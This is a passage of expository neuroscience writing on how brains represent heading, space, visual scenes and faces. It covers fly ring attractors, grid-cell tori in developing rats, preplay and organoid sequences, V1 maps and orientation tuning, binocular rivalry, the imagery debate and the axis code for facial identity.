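Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit in flies whose compass neurons responded to light. They created an artificial bump by illuminating one part of the ring, and the original bump faded, as in the toy example. When the light went off, the artificial bump settled to a normal brightness and either stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The drift is evidence against a simpler circuit in which whichever neurons are most active silence all the others. That circuit would also allow only one bump, but the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. The artificial bump instead moved gradually through neighbouring positions, as expected in a ring attractor. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called this the "clearest,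 cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

The wiring supports this interpretation. Researchers have traced the fly's neurons through electron-microscope images of very thin slices of brain. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance in the insect central complex* describes four main cell types in the circuit, three excitatory and one inhibitory. These cells are spread over the ellipsoid body and a second structure shaped like a handlebar, but their connections form a ring. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* notes that nobody has been able to measure the corresponding connections in mammals, so the evidence for ring attractors there is less direct.

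The fly's brain also uses the bump. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that stimulating shifting neurons while a fly was walking steadily in one direction made the bump jump. The fly typically turned in the direction that moved the bump back towards its old position, and in 40% of trials the bump returned there. The fly was correcting a change of heading that had not happened. This is a clear case of misrepresentation, and it shows that the bump represents heading in the strict sense.

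The heading code is distributed, since each neuron helps to represent a range of headings. It is also analogue, but it does not work as a set of symbols. It is invariant in one respect, because the same bump can represent a heading whether the fly sees a stripe, a landscape or nothing. But the bump slides smoothly from one heading to the next instead of settling into a few distinct categories, and the experiments give no sign that headings combine by rule into larger structures. The ring also supports the reply to Gallistel and King that continuing activity can serve as a memory, at least for tens of seconds.

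### An inborn ring with learned landmarks

In Seelig and Jayaraman's experiment, the angle between the bump and the stripe differed from fly to fly. One fly's bump might be at the top of the ring when the stripe was straight ahead, and another's at the bottom. No wedge stands for "stripe ahead" in all flies, so something other than the shared wiring must determine how a scene lines up with the ring.

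In *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes*, Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues (2019) showed that experience can set the angle between the bump and the scene. They moved an artificial bump through eight positions on the ring while rotating the scene in step with it, at an angle they had chosen. After five minutes of this, the bump kept to the new angle when the fly controlled the scene again. The procedure had no such effect in darkness or in flies without the light-sensitive protein. The researchers also produced a reversed map in the ring, so that the scene moved the bump in the opposite direction from usual.

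A simple learning rule explains these results. If a ring neuron and a compass neuron are active together, the inhibition between them weakens. When the same view returns, the compass neurons that were active before receive the least inhibition, and the bump moves to them. The fly can learn a whole map without seeing every view, because its turning signals carry the bump into parts of the ring that have not yet been paired with the scene. Training on half the ring realigned all of it in 6 of 10 flies, and training on a sixth did so in 7 of 20. *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2019) supports this explanation with electrical recordings from individual compass neurons, whose visual input changed after experience.

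These experiments show that the link to the scene is learned, but they do not test whether the ring is inborn. Kim and Hermundstad's flies were six to ten days old and had already walked, flown and seen. Two other facts suggest that the ring is inborn: flies have the same types of cells in the same arrangement, and this part of the brain is wired up in the pupa, before the adult fly has turned or seen anything. This is strong evidence that the wiring is inborn, but weaker evidence that the exact strengths of the connections are, because the fly might adjust them through use.

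Some vertebrates have the same division between ring and landmarks. In *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons*, Tanaka and Portugues (2026) found that head-direction neurons in zebrafish larvae follow several different scenes, and that the alignment between landmarks and heading varies from fish to fish and depends on experience.

### Head-direction, place and grid cells

Rats have three well-studied types of neuron for navigation. A head-direction cell fires when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor.

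Head-direction cells behave as if they were on a ring. When a rat enters a new room, their preferred directions rotate together, so two cells whose directions were 40 degrees apart remain 40 degrees apart. The equivalent structure for grid cells is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which travel in either of two directions leads back to the start. When a rat walks along one line of the grid, the activity of cells with the same grid spacing changes and then returns to its starting pattern after one spacing, and the same happens along a second line at an angle to the first. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in the grid-cell activity of adult rats.

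Because the pattern repeats, the activity of one group of grid cells does not identify which repeat the rat is in. Groups with different spacings can together distinguish positions over a longer distance. Along a straight line, groups with spacings of 30 and 40 centimetres return to the same joint state only every 120 centimetres, but the activity of each group is still an analogue of position.

### When the maps appear

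Two studies in 2010 recorded these cells in rat pups that were leaving the nest for the first time, a little over two weeks after birth. Langston and colleagues, in *Development of the Spatial Representation System in the Rat*, found that head-direction cells already behaved as they do in adults, while place cells and especially grid cells matured more slowly. Wills, Cacucci and colleagues, in *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*, also found adult-like direction signals from the start. Place cells were present too but kept becoming more precise, and stable grid cells appeared later and then matured quickly.

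These results left open whether the rats had learned the grid by exploring, or whether the grid-cell network already existed and only needed connecting to the outside world. Ulsaker-Janke, Waaga and colleagues (2023), in *Grid cells in rats deprived of geometric experience during development*, raised rats for their first few months in opaque spheres, which have no corners or straight walls. As adults these rats had grid cells, although some needed a few days in an ordinary environment before the cells fired in a stable pattern. The rats could still move about inside the spheres, so the experiment rules out learning from walls and corners but not learning from movement.

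Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, by looking for rings and tori before pups could explore. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, they recorded up to about 1,000 neurons at once in sleeping pups, starting eight days after birth. They found rings by day 9 and tori by day 10, when the pups' eyes and ears were still closed and they could not yet walk on four legs. There were several separate tori from the start, and they moved in coordination with the rings as soon as both could be recorded. When the pups began to explore, around day 15 or 16, the maps gradually lined up with landmarks, and the cells had stable grid patterns by three weeks of age.

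The tori appeared just as inhibition in the network was increasing, which fits attractor models, because these need inhibition to confine the activity. Ten-day-old pups have experienced touch, smell and being moved, but they have not walked through a space that a grid could map. So the map's structure forms before the experience it will later organise, as in the fly.

Finding a torus in recordings from a moving rat does not prove that the cells form an attractor network. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025) tested recordings by randomly shifting the time of each pulse. Shifts of about 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but left the cells' hexagonal firing patterns almost intact. A simple model of independent, unconnected cells supported the idea that rhythmic activity helps the torus to appear. Recordings from sleeping pups are less affected by this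 problem. Independent cells could trace out a torus if they all responded to the rat's changing position, but a sleeping pup's position does not change, so the coordination probably comes from inside the brain.

Learning could also produce these cells. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Balasubramanian (2026) trained an artificial network to predict what an animal would sense next from its movements and from incomplete information about what it had just sensed. The network developed both grid and place cells, although nobody had built in either type or a map of space. Place cells appeared first, as they do in pups. But the model learns from moving through an environment, and the pups had their tori before they could do that. The model may explain how the maps become accurate better than it explains where their structure comes from.

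Even an inborn ring may not work properly at first. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, studied head-direction cells in rat pups whose eyes had not yet opened. At that age, the cells' preferred directions are unstable. They traced the instability to weak turning signals, which moved the direction signal by less than the head had turned. In the toy ring, the bump would survive but not move far enough.

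### The dispute over preplay

As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. While it rests afterwards, the same cells often fire in the same order within a fraction of a second, which researchers call replay. In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies* (2011), Dragoi and Tonegawa proposed that some of these sequences exist before the animal has ever seen the track, which is called preplay. They recorded resting mice before their first run on a new track, and found bursts of activity in which place cells fired in the same order as they later did on the track. On this view, the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns a new experience to one of them.

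Silva, Feng and Foster disagreed in *Trajectory Events across Hippocampal Place Cells Require Previous Experience* (2015). They found sequences that traced a track only after rats had been on it.

The dispute is partly about how many matches to expect by chance. Five cells can fire in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If both forward and backward matches count, one random burst in 60 will match the track perfectly, so 600 bursts will contain about ten perfect matches. Researchers therefore compare the real bursts with shuffled ones, but the result can depend on what they shuffle. For example, if some cells tend to fire early in any burst, they may also fire early on the track, and comparing the real bursts with completely shuffled ones would make this tendency look like advance knowledge of a route.

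Grosmark and Buzsáki took a position between the two in *Diversity in neural firing dynamics supports both rigid and learned hippocampal sequences* (2016). In their account, some cells keep a fixed order from before the experience, while others join the sequence through learning. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues cite developmental evidence from Farooq and Dragoi (2019) that the rodent hippocampus, in the third week after birth, produces sequences like those it will later use on a straight track, and that further experience during that week does not improve them.

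Preplay would show that the hippocampus restricts which sequences are easy to learn, but not that a sequence represents a particular corridor before the animal has been there. The same sequence could have been used for a different corridor, and it comes to represent one when the animal's experience links the two.

### Sequences in brain organoids

In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2025, van der Molen and colleagues asked whether ordered firing needs any sensory experience. They used organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, which have no eyes, ears or body. They compared human and mouse organoids with slices of cortex from newborn mice and with flat cultures of mouse neurons that had been separated and left to reconnect without the normal organisation of brain tissue. The neurons lay on chips that could record from 1,024 sites at once.

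The organoids produced bursts of activity lasting several hundred milliseconds. In eight human organoids, an average of 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" neurons, as the researchers called them, reached their peak firing rates in a similar order from one burst to the next, and did so for hours. The other neurons varied much more. Blocking excitation between neurons stopped the sequences, while blocking inhibition increased the share of backbone neurons.

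Selecting neurons that fire in every burst might by itself favour regular ones, so the researchers randomised the timing of pulses while preserving each neuron's average rate and the population's overall activity. The sequences disappeared. The slices from newborn mice also had backbone sequences, but the flat cultures did not, so connecting neurons at random is not enough to produce them. Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that the sequences depend on an architecture that forms during development and not on experience.

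UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), made a larger claim than the data support when it described the brain as "preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world". The sequences are not representations in the strict sense, because an organoid receives no signals from a world that its activity could match or fail to match, and it has no other brain regions to use the activity and no behaviour to guide. A fixed order is not enough to make the activity a representation, since a music box also plays its notes in a fixed order without the order standing for anything.

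By the same standard, a torus in a ten-day-old pup is not yet a representation of place. But the torus has the structure that a map of space needs, and researchers have watched such maps become attached to landmarks. Nobody has shown that the organoids' sequences have the structure of any particular thing, or that a brain would later use them to represent that thing.

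## The map of the visual field, and where activity follows what is seen

The fly's compass mirrors only the fly's heading, whereas the primary visual cortex (V1) of a mammal mirrors a two-dimensional scene. Signals from the retina reach V1 through a relay deep in the brain called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN). The fibres keep their order on the way, so neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring neurons, an arrangement called a retinotopic map. Tootell and colleagues made one visible in *Deoxyglucose Analysis of Retinotopic Organization in Primate Striate Cortex* (1982). They injected monkeys with a radioactive sugar that builds up in active cells, showed them a flickering pattern of rings and spokes, and later placed slices of flattened cortex against film. The rings and spokes appeared on the film, bent but easy to recognise.

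The map gives most of its space to the centre of gaze. Horton and Hoyt, in *The Representation of the Visual Field in Human Striate Cortex* (1991), estimated that one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, covers about

17.3 / (E + 0.75) millimetres of human cortex,

where E is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees. Summed along a line, this gives about 15 millimetres for the first degree out from the centre and 1.5 millimetres for the degree between 10 and 11. The map is still an analogue, because points that are close together in the scene are close together on the cortex, except where the map splits between the two halves of the brain.

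### Edge detectors and the tests for symbols

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from V1 neurons in cats and found that spots of light had little effect, but a line or edge at a particular angle, in a particular small part of the view, made a cell fire strongly. That part of the view is the cell's receptive field, and the cell's preference for an angle is its orientation tuning. Some cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called simple, needed the edge in an exact position, while others, which they called complex, responded to it anywhere in a slightly larger area.

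In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed a circuit for simple cells. Each cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) responds to light in a small spot of the visual field, and a simple cell receives input from several LGN cells whose spots lie in a row. For example, a simple cell might have five inputs and fire only if at least three are active. It would fire for a bar of light along the row, which activates all five, but not for a bar across the row, which activates only one.

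Cells with the same preferred orientation lie in columns that run through the thickness of the cortex. A hexagon in view therefore produces a roughly matching pattern of active columns (Logothetis, 1998, *Single units and conscious vision*).

Edge detectors meet the three tests for symbols only in part. A complex cell responds to a vertical edge at several positions, so it has some invariance. But a vertical edge elsewhere in view activates a different cell, so no cell stands for "vertical edge" in general. A cell's firing rate also depends on both contrast and orientation. A cell that fires 40 times a second for a sharp vertical edge might fire 20 times a second for either a faint vertical edge or a sharp edge tilted by 20 degrees, and only the activity of other cells can distinguish these two cases.

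The cells' responses are clearly not categorical. As an edge rotates, the response of one group of cells falls smoothly while that of the next group rises, much as the fly's bump moves round its ring. The cells come closer to meeting the test of recombination, because the same cell helps to represent the side of a door and the upright of a letter T. But the position of the active cells on the map distinguishes a T from an L, without any rule for combining symbols.

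### How much of the map is inborn

Roger Sperry's experiments on frogs in the 1940s showed that a map of the visual field can form without guidance from experience. Sperry cut the optic nerve, turned the eye upside down and let the nerve grow back. The frogs then struck at prey in the wrong direction and never learned to correct the mistake. The fibres had returned to their original targets, even though the resulting map was useless. This indicates that chemical labels guide the fibres, regardless of whether the map helps the animal act successfully, at least in the frog's midbrain.

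In mammals, spontaneous activity refines the map. Before the retina can respond to light, waves of activity sweep across it, so neighbouring retinal cells fire together and distant ones fire at different times. If connections strengthen between cells that fire together, a neuron that starts with inputs from scattered points can end up with inputs from one small area. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* describes an experiment that used a drug to make the waves more frequent in young ferrets whose eyes were still closed. After their eyes opened, these ferrets had smaller receptive fields in the LGN than untreated ones. The waves carry information about the layout of the retina but none about the outside world, so the experiment separates the effect of activity from that of vision.

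Orientation tuning also comes before normal sight. V1 neurons in cats and ferrets have it when the eyes open, about one week after birth in kittens and one month in ferrets. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* reports the tuning even in ferrets kept in darkness since before light through their closed eyelids could affect their brains, so it doesn't depend on blurred vision through the lids. But inhibitory neurons in the ferret's visual cortex acquire their tuning after the eyes open, *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports.

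Tuning to the direction of motion does depend on vision. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* reports that it is very weak in ferrets at eye opening and grows over the following weeks if the animals can see. Experience could be instructive, meaning that what the animal sees determines what its cells respond to, or permissive, meaning that seeing lets the cells develop toward an outcome that is already fixed. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience* tested this by showing young ferrets stripes that moved in an irregular order. V1 neurons became selective for the irregular motion in ferrets that had never seen anything, but in ferrets with one to ten days of vision they became more selective for ordinary motion instead.

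Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, opened ferrets' eyes early and found abnormal responses in V1. Closed eyelids may therefore protect the circuit during a stage when visual input can easily disrupt its development.

In *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (1970), Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper asked whether an unusual environment could change orientation tuning. They kept kittens in the dark except for several hours a day inside a cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes, and later found no V1 cells tuned close to the missing orientation. But electrodes sample few cells, and other researchers had trouble reproducing an effect that strong. Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer (1999), in *Influence of experience on orientation maps in cat visual cortex*,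 imaged a whole area of cortex and found up to twice as much of it devoted to the orientation the cats had seen as to the one at right angles. Orientations the cats had never seen still occupied a large part. Loss of unused cells could not by itself explain the result, so some cells must have changed their preferred orientation. Experience can therefore alter orientation tuning, although dark rearing shows that the tuning can form without visual experience.

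A third kind of experiment changes the input that a cortical area receives. Surgeons remove part of the retina's usual target in newborn ferrets and cut the fibres that carry sound to the auditory thalamus, the relay for hearing. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that fibres from the retina then grow into the auditory thalamus, which at that age has not yet connected to the cortex. Signals from the eyes then reach the primary auditory cortex. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging and tractography* reports that neurons there develop tuning to orientation and direction, although the auditory thalamus keeps its normal arrangement of cells.

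The ferrets could also use this pathway. Researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, then destroyed the LGN to make them rely on the rewired pathway. The ferrets still responded to lights as lights until the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* objects that detecting a light does not require orientation tuning, so the behaviour does not show that the ferrets used the new edge detectors. The objection is sound, but it is not evidence against the tuning itself.

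The rewired ferrets count against the idea that genes build edge detectors specifically into V1. A general cortical circuit develops them if it receives signals from a retina. But the ferrets may not have learned to detect edges by seeing them, because spontaneous retinal waves would have reached the auditory cortex too. Orientation tuning is hardwired in the sense that it normally forms before visual experience, through genes and spontaneous activity. This fits the argument in *Rethinking Innateness* that genes specify an architecture more often than a detailed representation.

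Nobody can run such experiments on people, but large-scale organisation is already visible in newborns. *Functional organization of the human visual system at birth and across late gestation* (2025) analysed brain scans of 584 newborns and found three visual pathways with an adult-like layout. The pathway running towards the top of the brain was nearly mature, but the pathway containing the areas for recognising objects and faces was not. The scans measured which areas become more or less active together, so they can't show how individual neurons are tuned.

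### Binocular rivalry

Neural activity can map the image on the retina without matching what the animal perceives. Many visual neurons respond to their preferred stimulus even under anaesthesia. In awake animals, researchers can use binocular rivalry to separate the image from the perception. If one eye gets vertical stripes and the other horizontal stripes, people see each set alternately for a few seconds at a time, rather than a grid. The images stay the same, so neural activity that changes with the alternation reflects perception.

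Leopold and Logothetis (1996), in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, trained two monkeys to press levers to report which stripes they saw. To check the reports, they sometimes replaced one eye's image so that both eyes saw the same stripes, and the monkeys were right more than 95% of the time. Logothetis and Sheinberg later ran a similar experiment in the inferior temporal cortex, with a sunburst pattern for one eye and a picture such as a face for the other. Logothetis reviewed the results together with recordings from other areas:

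| Stage of the visual pathway | Neurons whose activity changed with the percept |
|---|---|
| LGN | None found |
| V1 and V2 | 18% (6 of 33) |
| V4 | 38% (26 of 68) |
| MT, an area for motion | 43% |
| Inferior temporal cortex and a neighbouring area | About 90% |

Only 12 of the 26 such neurons in V4 fired most when the monkey saw their preferred stripes. Another 6 fired most when those stripes were hidden, and the other 8 had no preferred orientation in ordinary viewing.

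Experiments on people also suggest that early visual areas process the hidden image. After someone stares at tilted lines, vertical lines appear to tilt the other way. This after-effect is just as strong when rivalry makes the tilted lines invisible part of the time.

Brain scans have given a different picture of V1. In *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception during binocular rivalry*, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues found that the fMRI signal there fluctuated strongly as perception alternated. The two methods measure different things, since the fMRI signal reflects more than the firing of the cells in an area. A study announced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) used a stronger magnet and scanned in finer detail. It traced rivalry to inhibition between left-eye and right-eye columns in the upper layers of V1, not to the LGN.

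V1 might start the competition even if most of its cells don't follow the outcome. One proposal is that conflicting images in the two eyes cause a general drop in V1 firing, which triggers the competition. In *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?*, Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed monkeys one image about 0.8 seconds before the other, which reliably makes the second image visible first. They found a brief increase in firing instead of the predicted drop. They suggest that rivalry may start because the cells responding to the earlier image have already adapted to it.

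### Perception without report

In all the experiments in which monkeys pulled levers, the neurons might have followed the decision to report instead of the percept. This is a serious concern for findings about the front of the brain. *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (Naber and Brascamp, 2015) discusses an fMRI study by Frässle and colleagues in which frontal activity at perceptual switches fell sharply when people watched without reporting.

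Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, inferred what monkeys saw from their gaze, using monkeys that had never learned to report it. They put a small dot in a different place on each eye's image and rewarded the monkeys for looking at a dot. A monkey that sees only the face sees only the face's dot, so its gaze reveals its percept. In people, gaze agreed with button presses 93% of the time on average. In the monkeys, 57% of neurons in one face area and 73% in a more advanced one followed the percept. Both shares are lower than 90% but still majorities.

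The neurons' responses also changed less during rivalry than when the researchers swapped the images. One explanation is that each response mixes the two images. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a face and 5 for a taco, and the visible image counts for 70% of its response and the hidden one for 30%. It would fire 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 15.5 times a second when the face is visible and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 when the taco is. The difference shrinks from 15 to 6. If the hidden taco were replaced by an image that makes the neuron fire 10 times a second, the response to the visible face would rise from 15.5 to 17.

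Hesse and Tsao tested this by keeping the visible image the same and changing the hidden one. A linear decoder was 74% accurate at identifying which of two images was hidden, and 88% accurate at identifying which was visible. The same neurons tended to carry both kinds of information. So the earlier figure of 90% does not mean that the inferior temporal cortex represents only what the animal sees. The mixed responses also differ from those expected of a symbol, which should be either present or absent.

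Recordings from humans give similar results. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) recorded from patients while an image flashed to one eye hid an image shown to the other. Between 64% and 69% of the selective neurons followed what the patients saw. Yet 35 of 36 face- or place-selective neurons responded less when the flash made their preferred image visible than when that image physically replaced the other. During rivalry, decoders could detect the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patients pressed a button. In *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception*, Gelbard-Sagiv, Mudrik and colleagues (2018) showed that neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found, also change their activity before a reported switch.

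Frontal activity also persists without reports. Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex without subjective reports*, showed monkeys upward motion in one eye and downward motion in the other. The eyes automatically drift with whichever motion the animal sees, so the monkeys did not have to report it. Of 364 prefrontal units selective for direction, 40% fired significantly more when the animal saw their preferred direction, and 4% did the opposite. The drop in Frässle's study therefore does not show that frontal neurons signal only reports, and *The No-Report Paradigm* reaches the same conclusion about earlier studies of this kind. Without reports, however, researchers must infer what the animal experienced, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out.

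### The imagery debate

People can also picture things that are not in front of them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have disputed whether these mental images are analogue or symbolic. The most famous evidence comes from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971), by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. They showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether the objects had the same shape. The time people took to answer increased linearly with the angle between the objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one object in their minds.

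Stephen Kosslyn, the main defender of map-like images, found a similar result for distance. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser had people memorise a map of an imaginary island, then focus on one landmark in their mental image and look for another. The further apart the landmarks were, the longer people took to find the second one. Kosslyn concluded that images are depictive, meaning that each part of the representation stands for a part of the object, and distances within the representation correspond to distances on the object.

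Zenon Pylyshyn, who later wrote with Fodor against connectionism, argued that images are descriptions in the same symbolic format as other thoughts. An image of a lamp on a table would be a structure like "on (lamp, table)", with further symbols for shapes and positions. Such a structure has no distances to cross, so he needed another explanation for the timing. In *The Imagery Debate* (1981), he proposed that people know that turning an object or looking across a map takes time, and reproduce those times because they are asked to imagine doing so. In one of his experiments, people imagined a map and judged the compass direction from one place to another, and they took no longer for places further apart.

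This explanation works less well when people are not asked to form an image. In *Spontaneous Imagery Scanning in Mental Extrapolation*, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker (1982) showed people a few dots, removed them, and then asked whether an arrow pointed to where one had been. The instructions did not mention imagery, yet people took longer to answer when the dot had been farther from the arrow.

Mental rotation is a problem for Kosslyn's account too. Shepard and Metzler found that people took no longer to imagine turning an object in depth than to imagine turning a drawing flat on the page. A flat map of the visual field could represent the flat turn by moving a pattern across its surface, but a turn in depth brings new surfaces into view, and the pattern does not contain the information needed to show them.

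Researchers have used brain imaging to test whether mental images are depictive. In *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex* (1995), Kosslyn, Thompson and colleagues had people close their eyes and imagine objects at different sizes. Larger images activated parts of V1 that represent areas further from the centre of gaze, as the retinotopic map predicts. But in *Visual mental imagery engages the left fusiform gyrus, but not the early visual cortex* (2021), Spagna and colleagues combined many imaging studies and found no consistent activity in early visual areas. *Vivid visual mental imagery in the absence of the primary visual cortex* (Bridge and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient with vivid imagery and almost no V1. If images are depictive, at least some of them must depend on areas other than V1.

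Even reliable activity in V1 would not settle the argument. During rivalry, most V1 neurons respond to an image that the animal does not see, so an active pattern on the map is not enough for a visual experience. Also, nothing in the brain looks at the map as an experimenter does. Scientific American's *How the Brain 'Constructs' the Outside World* makes this point about sensory neurons in general, and argues that their activity gains meaning only when the brain relates it to its own actions. A depictive theory therefore needs later circuits that use how close active points are to each other on the map. If those circuits only read out what each neuron signals, the spatial layout makes no difference, just as it makes no difference to a stored photograph if a computer scatters its pixels across memory.

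Interfering with the map gives stronger evidence. In *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the region around V1, then had people compare sets of stripes from memory. The pulses slowed their answers, which suggests that the task depended on that region, but not necessarily on the layout of the map. Farah, Soso and Dasheiff (1992) tested the role of the layout more directly in *Visual Angle of the Mind's Eye Before and After Unilateral Occipital Lobectomy*. They studied a patient before and after surgeons removed the visual cortex on one side, which represents half of the visual field. The largest image the patient could form became much narrower but no shorter, as a depictive theory predicts. Pylyshyn replied that the patient knew what it was like to see only half of the view and could have imagined things that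 way.

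## Face areas: how faces are coded and whether the areas are inborn

The map in V1 preserves the positions of things in view, but recognising a person depends on features that stay the same wherever the face appears. Neurons sensitive to such features lie further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex. Macaques have several small patches there in which many neurons fire more for faces than for other objects. Humans have comparable areas, and the best known is the fusiform face area on the underside of the brain. Researchers locate these areas by using fMRI to compare responses to faces and other things, and in monkeys they can then insert electrodes into them.

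Face areas seem good candidates for inborn symbols because they appear in much the same places in different individuals, and because a neuron that fired for one person's face at any angle would be a discrete unit that other circuits could reuse. The brain also uses their activity, since electrically stimulating face areas distorts how monkeys and people perceive faces but not other objects (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, The Transmitter, 2026).

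### The axis code

*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) gives the most influential account of how neurons in the face areas work. In this account, each face is a point in a space whose dimensions are facial features.

Suppose faces differed in only two features, the width of the face and the distance between the eyes. Each gets a score, with 0 for the average face. Anna, whose face is a little wide and whose eyes are far apart, is at (1, 2). A neuron multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results to a baseline. If neuron A has weights of 4 and 2 and a baseline of 20 pulses per second, its rate for Anna is

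20 + (4 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 28.

The weights (4, 2) define a direction in the space, which is the neuron's axis. The firing rate depends only on how far along this axis a face lies, which is called the face's projection onto the axis. Moving the face at right angles to the axis does not change the rate. Beth, at (2, 0), and Clara, at (0, 4), also give a rate of 28, so neuron A's rate does not distinguish the three women.

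A neuron with a different axis can tell these faces apart. Neuron B has weights of 2 and −2 and the same baseline, so its rate is 18 for Anna, 24 for Beth and 12 for Clara. A decoder that receives 28 from A and 18 from B can work out which face was shown. Subtracting the baselines gives 4w + 2e = 8 and 2w − 2e = −2, where w is width and e is eye distance. Adding the two equations gives 6w = 6, so w = 1 and e = 2, which are Anna's values.

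The main alternative is an exemplar code, in which a neuron fires most for one face and less for any other. The last column of the table shows an exemplar neuron that fires 40 times a second for Anna, and 10 fewer times a second for each unit of distance from Anna's position.

| Face | Position | Neuron A | Neuron B | Exemplar neuron for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 2) | 28 | 18 | 40 |
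| Beth | (2, 0) | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Clara | (0, 4) | 28 | 12 | 18 |
| Anna, exaggerated | (2, 4) | 36 | 16 | 18 |

Neurons would respond differently under the two codes. Neuron A would fire equally for three dissimilar faces, and more for a caricature of Anna than for Anna's own face. The exemplar neuron would fire more for Anna's face than for any other, including the caricature.

### Reconstructing faces from 205 neurons

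Chang and Tsao built a realistic face space from 200 photographs. They marked 58 points on each photograph to describe the shape of the face. They then warped all the photographs to the same average shape, so that the remaining differences described appearance, such as skin tone. They used statistical analysis to find the 25 dimensions along which shape varied most and the 25 along which appearance varied most. A computer could turn any point in this 50-dimensional space back into a picture.

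They showed two macaques 2,000 faces generated in this way and recorded from 205 neurons, 106 in the middle face patches and 99 in an anterior patch further along the pathway. On average, a neuron responded to about six of the 50 features. Neurons in the middle patches responded more to shape, and those in the anterior patch more to appearance. This suits the anterior patch to recognising people from different angles, because turning the head changes the visible shape of the face more than it changes the skin.

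To reconstruct a face, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 other faces and used it to predict the face's 50 features. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals. When the decoder chose which of 40 faces the monkey had seen, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The researchers had recorded the neurons one after another and pooled both monkeys, so the result measures the information that such neurons carry together and does not show that any part of the brain decodes faces this way.

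In a stricter test, Chang and Tsao designed faces for individual neurons. After finding a neuron's axis, they generated 144 faces that varied both along the axis and at right angles to it. Across 22 neurons, changes at right angles altered the firing rate only 8.5% as much as changes along the axis. In the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017), Tsao points out that with 50 dimensions, a face can change in 49 independent directions without affecting a given neuron.

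The axis code also predicted responses to new faces better than an exemplar code did. It explained 57% of the variation in firing for 32 neurons, while the exemplar code explained 42%. No model could have explained more than about 71%, because neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input.

### Why this counts against one cell per face

Some neurons in the anterior patch had looked like exemplar neurons because they fired for only a few of the people shown, whichever way the head was turned. Chang and Tsao found that sideways changes did not affect these neurons either. They differed from the rest only in that their firing rose steeply near one end of the axis. If neuron A fired only when its total exceeded 35, it would fire for the exaggerated Anna and for none of the other faces in the table. Tested only on those faces, it might look like a cell for the exaggerated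 Anna, but it would fire just as strongly for a very wide face with average eyes, at (4, 0), because the total is again 36. This explains why a highly selective cell can respond to several people who do not look alike.

So these patches represent identity with a distributed code, in which each neuron helps to represent every face and none stands for one person. The code is also analogue, because faces that are close together in the space produce similar population activity. It doesn't divide faces into a separate category for each person, since firing rates change smoothly as one face turns into another.

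Cao and colleagues (2025) describe axis coding as one kind of feature-based model, and contrast such models with those in which a few highly selective neurons represent each person. A brain could use both kinds of code in different places. Identifying a person takes a further step beyond coding facial features, and concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe may help with it.

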